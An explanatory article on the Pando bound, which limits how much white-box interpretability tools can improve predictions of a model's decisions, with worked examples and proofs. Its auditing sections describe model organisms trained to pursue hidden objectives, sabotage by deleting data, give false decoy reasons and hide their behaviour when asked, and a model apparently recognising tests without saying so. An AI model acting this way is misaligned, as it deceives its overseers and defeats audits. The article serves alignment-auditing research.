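# How much a white-box signal can improve predictions of a model's behaviour: the conditional mutual information bound

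## Predicting a model's decisions from outside and from inside

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of computation, and turns the result back into text. Anyone who can query the model can see the text, but reading the numbers requires access to the model's internals and tools for interpreting them, which interpretability research develops. One practical argument for this research is that someone who can look inside a model should be able to predict its behaviour better than someone who can only query it.

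Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve predictions of a model's decisions. The limit depends on one quantity, the conditional mutual information between the tool's output and the model's decision. Roughly, this is how much the output reduces uncertainty about the decision once the evaluator has taken everything else into account.

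### The prediction task

The most obvious use for such predictions is in auditing. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) defines an alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a model pursues hidden objectives. A model may behave well in every test its developers think of and still follow a rule that shows only in other circumstances. Nobody knows the true rule of an ordinary model, so researchers practise on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Anthropic trained one with a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. It later trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data, and ran another blind audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 model organisms covering 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret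 geopolitical loyalties.

*Pando* turns the audit into a prediction problem. Each of its model organisms reads a short description containing ten named fields, such as the details of a car for sale, and answers yes or no. Zhong and colleagues trained each model to follow a decision tree, a sequence of checks on one to four of the fields that determines the answer. The evaluator sees the model's answers on ten descriptions and must predict its answers on ninety others. The score is the share of correct predictions.

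In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test whether a predictor can judge if a given edit to a prompt would change a behaviour that nobody planted in the model. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. Someone who understood the cause of the error would have foreseen the change, so the task tests understanding, and its answer can be checked, which is usually not true of a prose account of a model's reasons. The researchers grant that anyone who holds the model could get the answer by running it on the edited prompt. But the task still somewhat resembles the auditor's real position, because no auditor can try every input that a model will meet in use.

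### Transcript, explanation and white-box signal

One of the car models in *Pando* follows a very simple rule. It answers yes if the car is used and no if it is new. The evaluator does not know this rule and can use up to three kinds of evidence.

The transcript D consists of the ten descriptions and the model's answers. In one entry, the model answered yes to a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, all-wheel drive, eight seats and a cloth interior, priced at $37,259. Many rules fit a single entry like this, and several may still fit all ten.

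The explanation, V, is the text that the model produces when someone asks why it decides as it does. Zhong and colleagues obtain it by prefilling, which means that they start the model's reply with "yes, because" and let the model continue. For this car model the continuation was empty, because they had trained it on answers without reasons. They trained some other models to add the true reason after the answer, and others to add a reason from a decoy rule that shares no fields with the real one. A reader can't tell from the wording of a decoy reason that it is false. In their illustration, a model judges whether a request violates a policy. Its real rule uses the level of oversight, whether logging is off and a risk score, but its stated reason refers to the user's authorisation, the complexity of the request and the user's trust score.

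The white-box signal, W, is the output of a tool that reads the model's weights, activations or gradients. (Activations are the numbers in the intermediate layers; gradients measure how the output responds to small changes earlier in the computation.) For the used BMW, one such tool gave the correct field, "condition", the highest score, 7.85, but "price" was close behind at 6.82. "Year" scored 4.80, and the other seven fields scored lower, down to 0.91 for colour. In *Pando* the tool runs on the ten inputs of the transcript and never on the input whose answer the evaluator has to predict. Activations from the last layers on that input would more or less contain the answer. Karvonen and colleagues similarly bar their predictors from intervening on the prompt or on the model's internals, since an intervention could reproduce the experiment whose result they want predicted.

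X is the fresh test input, and Y is the model's decision on it, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The black-box evidence, Z = (D, V, X), is everything an evaluator has without looking inside the model.

### What the tools produce

White-box tools differ considerably in the information they give the evaluator. Gradient attribution computes how sharply the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" would respond to a tiny change in each piece of the input. *Pando* adds up the results into one number per field. Because raw gradients become noisy in deep networks, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with coefficients that come from passing the output score backwards through the layers. The rules for doing so are designed, among other things, to preserve the total from one layer to the next. The BMW scores above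 come from relevance patching. *RelP* compared both methods with the slower, more direct method of swapping an internal activation for its value on another input and measuring the effect on the output. For one class of components in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with these direct measurements was 0.006 for the gradient method's scores and 0.956 for those of relevance patching.

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) described in *interpreting GPT*, decodes activations from the middle of the network as if they came from the final layer, giving a list of candidate next words at each depth. In the car model, the early layers yield punctuation and fragments, and by layer 12 of 26 the leading candidate is already "yes". An evaluator can learn from this roughly where the answer forms, but not what it depends on.

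A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues found these features easier to interpret than those of comparable methods (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023). In a hypothetical example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the activation on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" might split into features for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports. For the BMW, the evaluator receives lists of features with short labels such as "describing condition" and "car brands and models".

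Circuit tracing also maps the connections between features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace parts of the model with more interpretable components and draw a graph for a given prompt. Its nodes include the active features, the words of the prompt and the possible outputs, and its edges show how strongly one node raises or lowers another. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they test it by perturbing features in the original model and checking for the effects the graph implies.

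Two newer tools produce ordinary prose. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, demonstrate it on models trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. In one example, the oracle names the secret word, "tree", from the activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes activations without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one network to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. They reward the first network for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. They used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found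 signs that the model represented a situation as a test without saying so in its output. The descriptions can include false details, such as a king whom the prompt never mentions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extend the method to reduce the number of false claims.

### The elicitation confounder

An investigator who uncovers a model's hidden behaviour with one of these tools would be wrong to credit the tool if a few well-chosen questions would have revealed the same behaviour. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, where elicitation means getting information out of a model by prompting it.

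The worry has some basis in earlier work. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their model organisms, after learning the hidden behaviour, often disclosed it when asked directly, and needed a further round of training to stop. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues found that auditors given information from the activations of secret-keeping models did better in most settings than auditors who saw only inputs and outputs. But the study also tested black-box tricks, and according to *Activation Oracles*, the best of these was to have the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". If a white-box tool beats plain questioning but loses to a trick this simple, it is unclear whether access to the model's activations is worthwhile.

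The baseline has to be as strong as the black-box evidence allows. Zhong and colleagues fix the number of queries, give every evaluator the same transcript, and use training to control whether the model's explanation is true, absent or misleading. They then add only the tool's output and see what changes. The quantity of interest is how much information about the decision this output adds for an evaluator who already has Z, not how much it carries on its own.

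### Measuring information about a yes-or-no decision

The car model is close to deterministic, so the probability of a yes describes the evaluator's uncertainty about which rule the model follows. Zhong and colleagues drew the rules at random, and many possible models, each with a different rule, could have given the same ten answers. The probability of a yes is the share of those models, weighted by how likely each one is, that would answer yes to the new car.

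Suppose that every used car in the transcript cost less than $40,000 and every new car cost more. The rules "yes if used" and "yes if under $40,000" then fit the answers equally well. Suppose also that the evaluator has ruled out all other rules and has no reason to prefer either of these. If the next car is used and costs $60,000, the first rule gives yes and the second gives no, so the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.5 to a yes.

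**Entropy** puts a number on this uncertainty. For a yes-or-no variable with probability p of a yes it is

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0 ln 0 counts as 0. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Entropy is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693 nats (exactly one bit), and it falls to zero when the answer is certain.

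| Probability of a yes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in nats | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.325 | 0.056 | 0 |

Entropy falls slowly at first as the probability rises from 0.5. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 removes only 0.08 nats, while going from 0.7 to 0.9 removes 0.29. Close to an even guess, a small amount of information can therefore accompany a sizeable shift in probability, which affects how much a weak signal can improve accuracy.

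Suppose the evaluator now consults a tool that ranks the fields by importance, and that it ranks the true field above its rival nine times in ten, whichever field is the true one. The tool ranks "condition" first, so the probability of a yes rises from 0.5 to 0.9. There are two common ways to measure that change.

**Kullback-Leibler divergence** compares a distribution P with a reference distribution Q. If P gives a yes probability p and Q gives it probability q, then

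KL(P‖Q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average penalty, on a logarithmic scale, for forecasting with Q when P is correct. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For a yes-or-no outcome, if P gives "yes" a probability of p = 0.9 and Q gives it q = 0.5, the divergence is 0.368 nats. Swapping the two probabilities gives 0.511 nats, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The author nostalgebraist had to add this point to *interpreting GPT* after using the divergence to compare a model's middle layers with its last one.

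**Total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a yes-or-no variable, it is the difference between the two probabilities of a yes, |p − q|, which here is 0.4. It is symmetric, unlike the divergence, and is on the same scale as accuracy, which is a probability.

Both of these describe a single reading of the tool. **Mutual information** averages over all the readings it might give. Write H(Y) for the entropy of the decision and H(Y|W) for the entropy that remains, on average, after one sees W. Then

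I(Y;W) = H(Y) − H(Y|W).

For the used car at $60,000, the tool ranks "condition" first half the time, which raises the probability of a yes to 0.9, and "price" first the other half, which lowers it to 0.1. The remaining entropy is 0.325 nats either way, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. This matches the divergence above because mutual information always equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones. For a yes-or-no decision, it lies between 0 and 0.693 nats. If a tool ranked "price" first for every model, whatever the rule, the evaluator's probability would stay at 0.5 and the mutual information would be zero, however detailed the tool's output.

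**Conditional mutual information** makes the same calculation with the black-box evidence already in hand:

I(Y;W|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|Z,W).

The conditional mutual information also equals the average divergence between the evaluator's probabilities with the tool, P(Y|Z,W), and without it, P(Y|Z). The average is over everything that can vary, including the test input. Suppose all the test cars are used, and half cost $60,000 and half cost $20,000. On the expensive cars, the tool adds 0.368 nats, as before. On the cheaper cars, both remaining rules give yes, so the evaluator is already certain and the tool adds nothing. The conditional mutual information is the average of the two, 0.184 nats.

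Conditioning can also raise the mutual information between the tool's report and the decision. Suppose half the test cars are used and cost $60,000, and the other half are new and cost $20,000. The rule "yes if used" gives a yes only for the used cars, and the rule "yes if under $40,000" gives a yes only for the new ones. An evaluator who knows that the tool ranked "condition" first but hasn't seen the car still has to give a yes a probability of 0.5. The same is true whatever the tool reports, so the mutual information is zero. Once the evaluator sees the car, it rises to 0.368 nats. Z has to include the test input because a ranking of fields helps predict the decision only when combined with the values of those fields.

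The elicitation confounder appears in the same arithmetic. If the model had completed "yes, because" by citing the car's used condition, and the evaluator had good reason to trust such completions fully, the evaluator would have known the rule and assigned probability 1 to a yes for the used car at $60,000 before consulting the tool. The tool's output would then have had zero conditional mutual information with the decision, although the same output provided 0.368 nats to an evaluator without the explanation.

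## The bound and its proof

Black-box evidence often only partly determines how a model will behave. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can then improve predictions of that behaviour. They label the result Proposition 2.1 but elsewhere call it Theorem 2.1.

A predictor, in their sense, is any rule that turns the available evidence into a yes or a no. Optimal accuracy is the highest probability of a correct prediction that any such rule can reach:

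Acc*(D,V) = sup Pr[f(D,V,X) = Y], over all predictors f

Acc*(D,V,W) = sup Pr[g(D,V,W,X) = Y], over all predictors g

Here "sup" (supremum) means the highest value, or the value that the best predictors approach. Both f and g see the test input X, although the notation on the left leaves it out. The result is

0 ≤ Acc*(D,V,W) − Acc*(D,V) ≤ √(½ I(Y;W|D,V,X)).

The optimal gain is at least zero and at most the square root of half the conditional mutual information between the tool's output and the decision. The gain is therefore zero when that information is zero.

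Zhong and colleagues don't name the unit of information, but the factor of ½ is correct for nats. An evaluator who uses bits in the same formula still gets a valid bound, but it is about 20% higher than necessary.

### A model with two candidate rules

Suppose a model reads two yes-or-no fields, A and B, and copies one of them as its answer. A coin toss before training decided which one. In the transcript, A and B have the same value in every entry, and the transcript contains no explanation of the model's answers. The evaluator therefore assigns probability ½ to the model copying A and ½ to it copying B. In the test inputs, the two fields vary independently, and each is yes half the time.

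On half of the test inputs the fields agree, so the evaluator knows the answer. On the other half they disagree, and the evaluator can only guess. The optimal accuracy is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

Suppose the evaluator also has a tool that identifies which field the model copies and is right 80% of the time, whichever field it is. When the fields disagree, the evaluator's best policy is to predict the value in the field the tool identifies. Optimal accuracy rises to ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.90, a gain of 0.15.

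The tool adds no information on the half of the test inputs where the fields agree. On the half where they disagree, it reduces the entropy of the decision by 0.193 nats, from 0.693 to 0.500. The average reduction over all test inputs is 0.096 nats, which gives a bound of √(½ × 0.096) = 0.22. The true gain of 0.15 is below this, as the bound requires.

The transcript in this example would be unlikely if the evaluator had drawn the ten inputs at random from the same source as the test inputs. The fields would agree in all ten only once in 1,024 attempts, and a single disagreement would reveal the rule. The example is more realistic if the evaluator's queries came from a narrower range of inputs than the model receives later. The inequality covers both situations, because every step of the proof works with D fixed. It therefore holds for each transcript as well as on average over transcripts.

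### The proof, step by step

The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor that receives W can ignore it, so the best predictor with W is at least as good as the best one without it. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove this for any way of scoring predictions, not just accuracy. The inequality applies only to optimal predictors, and a real evaluator may well do worse after reading a misleading tool output.

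To prove the right-hand inequality, let Z be the black-box evidence (D, V, X), as before. Let η(Z) be the probability of a yes given Z, and η(Z,W) the probability of a yes given both Z and the tool's output W.

**Optimal accuracy.** The best predictor picks the likelier answer: yes if η is at least ½, and no otherwise. Its chance of being right is the larger of η and 1 − η, which equals ½ + |η − ½|. Averaging over all the evidence that might turn up, with E for the average, gives

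Acc* = ½ + E|η − ½|.

Accuracy therefore depends only on how far the evaluator's probability is from 0.5, on average. In the two-field example without the tool, this distance is 0.5 on half the inputs and 0 on the other half, so the average is 0.25 and the accuracy is 0.75. With the tool, the distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so the average is 0.40 and the accuracy is 0.90.

**From distance to movement.** Subtracting one accuracy from the other cancels the ½ and leaves

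gain = E[|η(Z,W) − ½| − |η(Z) − ½|] ≤ E|η(Z,W) − η(Z)|.

The inequality holds because a probability's distance from ½ can't grow by more than the probability moves. If the tool moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the distance grows by 0.3, which is the full movement. If it moves the probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the distance doesn't change. All the movements in the example are away from ½, so the right-hand side is 0.15, the same as the gain.

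For a yes-or-no decision, the movement |η(Z,W) − η(Z)| equals the total variation distance between the evaluator's probabilities with the tool, P(Y|Z,W), and without it, P(Y|Z). We can therefore apply a standard inequality to it.

**Pinsker's inequality.** For any two distributions P and Q,

TV(P,Q) ≤ √(½ KL(P‖Q)),

where TV is the total variation distance and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the step that brings information into the proof, and it is also where the ½ under the root comes from. It requires natural logarithms, as Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, point out when they use it.

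*KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) gives a short proof of Pinsker's inequality for yes-or-no outcomes. The proof fixes the reference probability q and treats the divergence as a function of the other probability, u. At u = q, the divergence and its slope are both zero. The second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, is 1/(u(1 − u)), which is at least 4 because u(1 − u) is at most ¼. Together, these facts imply that the divergence is at least 2(u − q)², twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. Rearranging gives the inequality.

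Applied to each possible reading of the tool, this gives

gain ≤ E√(½ KL(P(Y|Z,W)‖P(Y|Z))).

In the example, the divergence is 0.193 nats where the fields disagree. The square root of half that is 0.310, slightly more than the true movement of 0.3. The root is zero on the other half of the inputs, so its average over all inputs is 0.155.

**Jensen's inequality.** The last expression is an average of square roots, and the proof needs the square root of an average. The square-root curve flattens as it rises, so the average of several roots is never more than the root of the average. (The roots of 0 and 1 average 0.5, while the root of their average is 0.71.) Moving the average inside the root can only raise the right-hand side:

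gain ≤ √(½ E[KL(P(Y|Z,W)‖P(Y|Z))]).

In the example, it rises from 0.155 to 0.220. This step accounts for nearly all of the gap between the gain and the bound, because the tool's information is concentrated on half of the inputs.

**Conditional mutual information.** The average divergence under the root equals I(Y;W|Z), by the identity in the previous section. Substituting this completes the proof.

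### A shorter route, and earlier versions

Another proof of the bound avoids Jensen's inequality. It is adapted from *Predicting the ancestral character changes in a tree* (2013), a paper on inferring ancestors' traits in an evolutionary tree. Suppose we replace the tool's output with its output for another model, drawn at random from those that share the same black-box evidence. The divergence between the real situation and this scrambled one is exactly I(Y;W|Z). By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that a given predictor is right can differ between the two situations by at most √(½ I(Y;W|Z)). In the scrambled situation the tool's output adds nothing to the black-box evidence, so no predictor can beat Acc*(D,V). Hence no predictor in the real situation can beat Acc*(D,V) by more than √(½ I(Y;W|Z)).

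This version does not rely on Y having only two values, so the same limit applies to a model that chooses among many options, as long as the score is the share of correct predictions.

The 2013 result has no conditioning. It limits how much a signal can raise accuracy above always guessing the most common answer. Makhdoumi and colleagues derived a similar limit in their work on privacy, for how much better an analyst can guess a person's private data after seeing related data the person released. Their bound covers any scoring rule with limited penalties. For a simple right-or-wrong score, it is four times as large as the bound in *Pando*, which makes it much weaker.

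The closest earlier result is by Xu and Raginsky. They study a learner that sees some labelled examples from a source with unknown parameters and must predict the next label. They proved that knowing the parameters exactly would improve the learner's accuracy by at most the square root of half the conditional mutual information between the parameters and the next label, given the examples and the new input. If the examples are the transcript and the parameters are the model's weights, this is the *Pando* bound for a tool that reveals all the weights. Zhong and colleagues replace the full parameters with the partial view that a tool provides, and they include the model's own explanation in the evidence. The inequality was already known in substance, and their contribution is to apply it to the elicitation confounder.

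### The population of models

The probabilities in the proof range over models as well as inputs, even though an auditor usually has just one model to examine. If they described a single deterministic model, its decision Y would be a fixed function of X, and that function is one of the predictors f in the definition of optimal accuracy. Acc*(D,V) would then equal 1 even with an empty transcript, the conditional mutual information would be zero, and no tool could improve the accuracy. This would be true even if the evaluator didn't know the function, because the definition requires only that a perfect predictor exists.

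The bound becomes informative when a single predictor is used for a population of models that behave differently. The two-field example has two such models. For *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues trained 720, each on a newly drawn random decision tree. Every path through a tree checks each of its one to four fields once. The researchers split numeric fields at the median and assigned the answers so that between 40% and 60% were yes. There were 20 models for each combination of four tree depths, three kinds of explanation and three scenarios (cars, films and policy violations).

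The ideal predictor uses complete knowledge of this population, including how training goes wrong. Zhong and colleagues kept a model if it matched its tree on more than 95% of validation inputs, so a model sometimes departs from its tree. When it does, Y is the model's answer rather than the tree's.

One baseline in *Pando* approximates the optimal predictor by sampling many decision trees, keeping those that fit the transcript, and taking a majority vote. The main experiment instead uses GPT-5.1 to infer each rule. The researchers prompt it to give a concise rule and recommend Occam's razor, but don't tell it how they drew the trees. Such a predictor falls short of the optimum both with and without the tool, possibly by different amounts, so its measured gain can be smaller or larger than the optimal gain.

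For an ordinary model, it is less clear what population an auditor should use, because nobody drew the model's hidden rule from a known list. The auditor can still use the bound by assigning probabilities to the rules the model might follow, but the result depends on those probabilities. In the two-field example, an auditor who was already 95% sure that the model copies field A would gain nothing from a tool that is right 80% of the time, because A would remain more likely even when the tool named field B.

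When a model answers partly at random, some uncertainty remains however much the auditor knows about it. Suppose a model gives its usual answer nine times in ten and the opposite answer otherwise, at random. An auditor who knew every weight could predict its answer with an accuracy of at most 0.9. Xu and Raginsky call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric, and separate it from the epistemic uncertainty that comes from not knowing the parameters. A tool that reads the weights can reduce only the epistemic part, which is all of the uncertainty when the model is deterministic.

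Xu and Raginsky also show how the epistemic part shrinks as the transcript grows. If the queries come from the same source as the test inputs, the information that the parameters add about the next answer, beyond n known examples, is at most 1/n of the information those examples provide about the parameters. No tool output derived from the weights can be more informative than the weights, so the limit applies to every such tool.

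In a simplified version of *Pando*'s easiest models, each model checks one of ten fields against a fixed cut-off for that field, and may answer yes on either side of it. This gives 20 possible rules, so the examples can hold at most ln 20, or about 3 nats, of information about which rule is in force. After ten random examples, at most 0.30 nats remain for any tool to supply, and the bound on the gain is 0.39. After a hundred, the figures are 0.03 nats and 0.12. The information actually left is probably far below these ceilings, but they show that a tool has the most room to help when queries are scarce.

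### What the signal may be computed from

The proof places no restriction on W, so the inequality holds even for a tool that runs on the test input and outputs the model's answer. In the two-field example, such a tool would supply 0.347 nats and raise optimal accuracy from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25 against a bound of 0.42. But the evaluator would then have the answer it was supposed to predict, which is why *Pando* requires tools to run only on the transcript's inputs.

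Activations can predict a model's decision early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external software tool in response to a request. The probe made its prediction before the model had written any of its reasoning. Its score was the probability that it ranked a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored above 0.95 in three of four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth.

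Sometimes a probe can read a model's answer from its activations only just before the model writes it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe for the final answer did no better than chance sixteen tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before. By then the activations have to contain whatever the model needs to write the next word. An evaluator with access to them would predict the answer very well, but this would be close to reading the answer as the model writes it.

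Researchers met the same problem with older methods of explaining classifiers. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether such explanations help people predict a classifier's output. One of the methods, LIME, approximates the classifier near a given input with a simple linear model, and its explanation includes a predicted probability that usually reveals the output. Even so, three earlier studies had asked people to predict the output on the same inputs that were explained. Hase and Bansal instead showed participants 16 examples, first without explanations and later with them, and each time asked them to predict the output on other inputs. *Pando* makes essentially the same comparison between evaluators with and without a tool.

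A method can also leak the answer without displaying it. SHAP, another widely used method, assigns each part of the input a contribution, which by definition add up to the classifier's output. According to *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), an algorithm trained on more than 1,000 examples with SHAP explanations could predict the output almost perfectly. Relevance patching could leak the output in a similar way if it ran on the test input, since its rules also aim to preserve the total.

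In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) describe an extreme case in which an "explanation" could highlight the first word of the input whenever the answer is 0 and the second word whenever it is 1. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every answer without understanding the model. They therefore give the student, a second model that learns to predict the first, explanations during training but not at test time.

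Even if the tool never sees the test input, Pruthi and colleagues note that an explanation consisting of all the model's weights would allow perfect prediction. The ideal predictor in the *Pando* bound has unlimited computation, so it could use those weights to run the model on X. Under the bound, a raw copy of the weights is therefore the best possible white-box signal, even though no human reader could use it. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only explanations that people can read, and by using students whose architecture differs from the original model's. The bound has no such restrictions, which is one reason to consider predictors with limited computation later.

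In tests with edited prompts, the tool gets information somewhat closer to the answer. Karvonen and colleagues let their tools read activations from the original conversation and then ask about an edited version. The predictor can see what the model did in the original, and the edited prompt is X. The activations may show how the model handled the passage that the edit changes, but they do not contain its response to the new wording.

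Finally, the bound compares two accuracies given the same transcript, D. An auditor who uses a tool to decide what to ask next will get a different transcript, and may predict better because of the questions as well as the tool's output. The bound does not limit the improvement that comes from choosing questions. That improvement cannot occur in *Pando*, where every evaluator gets the same randomly drawn queries.

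## How much accuracy a given amount of information can buy

Besides the square-root bound, the gain is also limited to 1 − Acc*(D,V), the share of decisions that the best black-box predictor gets wrong, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. For a yes-or-no decision this share is at most 0.5, since picking the likelier answer is right at least half the time. The square-root bound exceeds 0.5 once the information exceeds 0.5 nats, and it reaches 0.59 at the maximum of 0.693 nats, so it adds no constraint over that range. With a more accurate baseline, the bound stops adding a constraint at a lower amount of information. If the best black-box predictor is already right 90% of the time, the gain can't exceed 0.10, and the square-root bound rises above that at 0.02 nats.

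The bound is almost exact when the black-box evidence leaves the probability of a yes at 0.5 on every test input and the tool is weak. A tool that is right 55% of the time then improves accuracy by 0.05. It supplies 0.0050 nats of information, for which the bound is 0.0500. With a factor smaller than ½ under the root, the bound would therefore fail in some cases. The bound is looser for stronger tools. For a tool that is right 80% of the time, the gain is 0.30 and the bound is 0.31. For one that is always right, the gain is 0.50 and the bound is 0.59.

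Evaluators seldom know so little, though, and any knowledge they already have raises the amount of information that a given gain requires.

### The price of five points

Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain about something that can usually be predicted correctly. For a yes-or-no decision, the entropy left after seeing the evidence is at most h(e), where e is the probability that the best prediction is wrong. The proof in *Quantum information theory* becomes very short when there are only two answers. Anyone who knows the prediction and whether it is wrong also knows the decision. Given the evidence, the uncertainty about the decision therefore equals the uncertainty about whether the prediction is wrong, which is at most h(e).

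Suppose the evaluator is equally confident on every test input, with a probability p of being right. The entropy without the tool is then exactly h(p). If the tool raises the accuracy by δ, the entropy with the tool is at most h(p + δ), by Fano's inequality. Subtracting gives

I(Y;W|Z) ≥ h(p) − h(p + δ).

To raise accuracy from 0.75 to 0.80, a tool must supply at least 0.562 − 0.500 = 0.062 nats. Rearranging the square-root bound also gives a minimum, I ≥ 2δ², but for the same five-point gain this is only 0.005 nats, about a twelfth as much.

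A tool can achieve the gain with exactly 0.062 nats. Suppose the evaluator's probability of a yes is 0.75, and the tool raises it to 0.80 eleven times in twelve and lowers it to 0.20 the other time. In both cases, the more likely answer is right 80% of the time.

These accuracies are close to some real ones. For the *Pando* models that give no explanation, Zhong and colleagues' predictor was right 75.0% of the time from the transcript alone and 79.7% with relevance patching. These accuracies are measured, not optimal, and the predictor's confidence was far from uniform. It was right 94.4% of the time on models whose rule used one field and 57.2% on those whose rule used four. When an average combines near-certain predictions with near-guesses like this, the same five-point gain can require much less information.

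In the extreme case, an evaluator reaches 75% accuracy by being certain on half of the inputs and guessing at random on the rest. To gain five points overall, the tool must raise accuracy on the uncertain half from 0.5 to 0.6. This takes 0.693 − 0.673 = 0.020 nats on those inputs and none on the others, for an average of 0.010 nats, a sixth of the earlier figure.

Feder and Merhav (1994), in *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability*, worked out which combinations of error probability and entropy are possible. For two answers and an error probability e, the entropy in nats lies between 2e ln 2 and the binary entropy h(e). An evaluator who is right 75% of the time can have anything from 0.347 to 0.562 nats of uncertainty left. Evaluators reach the upper limit, which is Fano's, when they are equally unsure on every input, and the lower limit when they are certain on some inputs and consider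 both answers equally likely on the rest. The two baselines above are these two extremes.

*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) gives a simple proof of the lower limit. On any one input, the chance of error is the smaller of η and 1 − η, where η is the probability of a yes. Plotted against η, this is a triangle that rises from 0 to a peak of ½ at η = ½, then falls back to 0. Half the entropy, measured in bits, equals the error at the triangle's three corners and is larger everywhere else. The error is therefore at most half the entropy in bits on every input, and so on average too. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (Hu and Xing, 2012) reports that Kovalevskij possibly derived the result first, in 1965, and that several others then found it independently. Fano had proposed his inequality in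 1952.

The table gives the smallest amount of information, in nats, that can raise accuracy by five points from various baselines.

| Baseline accuracy | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally confident on every input | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| Certain on some inputs, coin-flips on the rest | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.069 |
| Square-root bound turned round | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

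The last row is constant because the square-root bound does not depend on the baseline accuracy. At a baseline of 95%, a five-point gain means removing every remaining error, which requires at least 14 times as much information as the bound implies.

### A tighter bound for a known baseline

The same reasoning gives a bound that takes the baseline into account. If the black-box predictor is wrong on an input with probability q, reducing that probability by d takes at least h(q) − h(q − d) nats of information. The derivative of this bound with respect to d is ln((1 − q + d)/(q − d)). Since q is at most ½, the derivative is at least ln((q + d)/(q − d)), which is at least 2d/q. Integrating from zero shows that the reduction takes at least d²/q nats.

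The average of d over all inputs is the gain, and the average of q is 1 − Acc*(D,V). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of d²/q is at least the square of the first average divided by the second. Rearranging gives

gain ≤ √((1 − Acc*(D,V)) × I(Y;W|Z)).

The new bound replaces the ½ under the root with the baseline error rate. The two bounds agree when the baseline is a coin-flip, and otherwise the new one is lower. In the two-field example, where the tool supplied 0.096 nats and baseline accuracy was 75%, the bound drops from 0.22 to 0.155, close to the true gain of 0.15. For an evaluator whose baseline accuracy is 95%, the new bound is less than a third of the original.

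This version of the bound requires the optimal black-box accuracy, which is harder to find than the accuracy of a particular predictor. If a real predictor is right 75% of the time, the optimum may be higher. Using 75% is still safe, because overstating the error rate only makes the bound larger than necessary.

### Information that never changes the prediction

Both bounds are upper limits, and the gain from a tool can fall short of them by any amount. Suppose the evaluator's probability of a yes is 0.8 on every input, and the tool moves it to 0.9 or 0.7 with equal chance. The evaluator predicts yes with or without the tool, so accuracy stays at 0.8, the average of 0.9 and 0.7. But the tool has supplied 0.500 − 0.468 = 0.032 nats, for which the square-root bound allows a gain of 12.7 percentage points and the tighter version allows 8 points.

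The evaluator's probabilities with the tool average to the probability without it. Readings that strengthen a prediction are therefore offset by readings that weaken it, and accuracy rises only if some readings reverse the prediction. The gain in accuracy equals the probability of a reversal multiplied by how much more probable the new answer is than the old one, on average, when a reversal occurs. The tool that raised accuracy from 0.75 to 0.80 reversed the prediction one time in twelve. When it did, the new answer had a probability of 0.8 and the old one 0.2, so the gain was 0.6/12 = 0.05.

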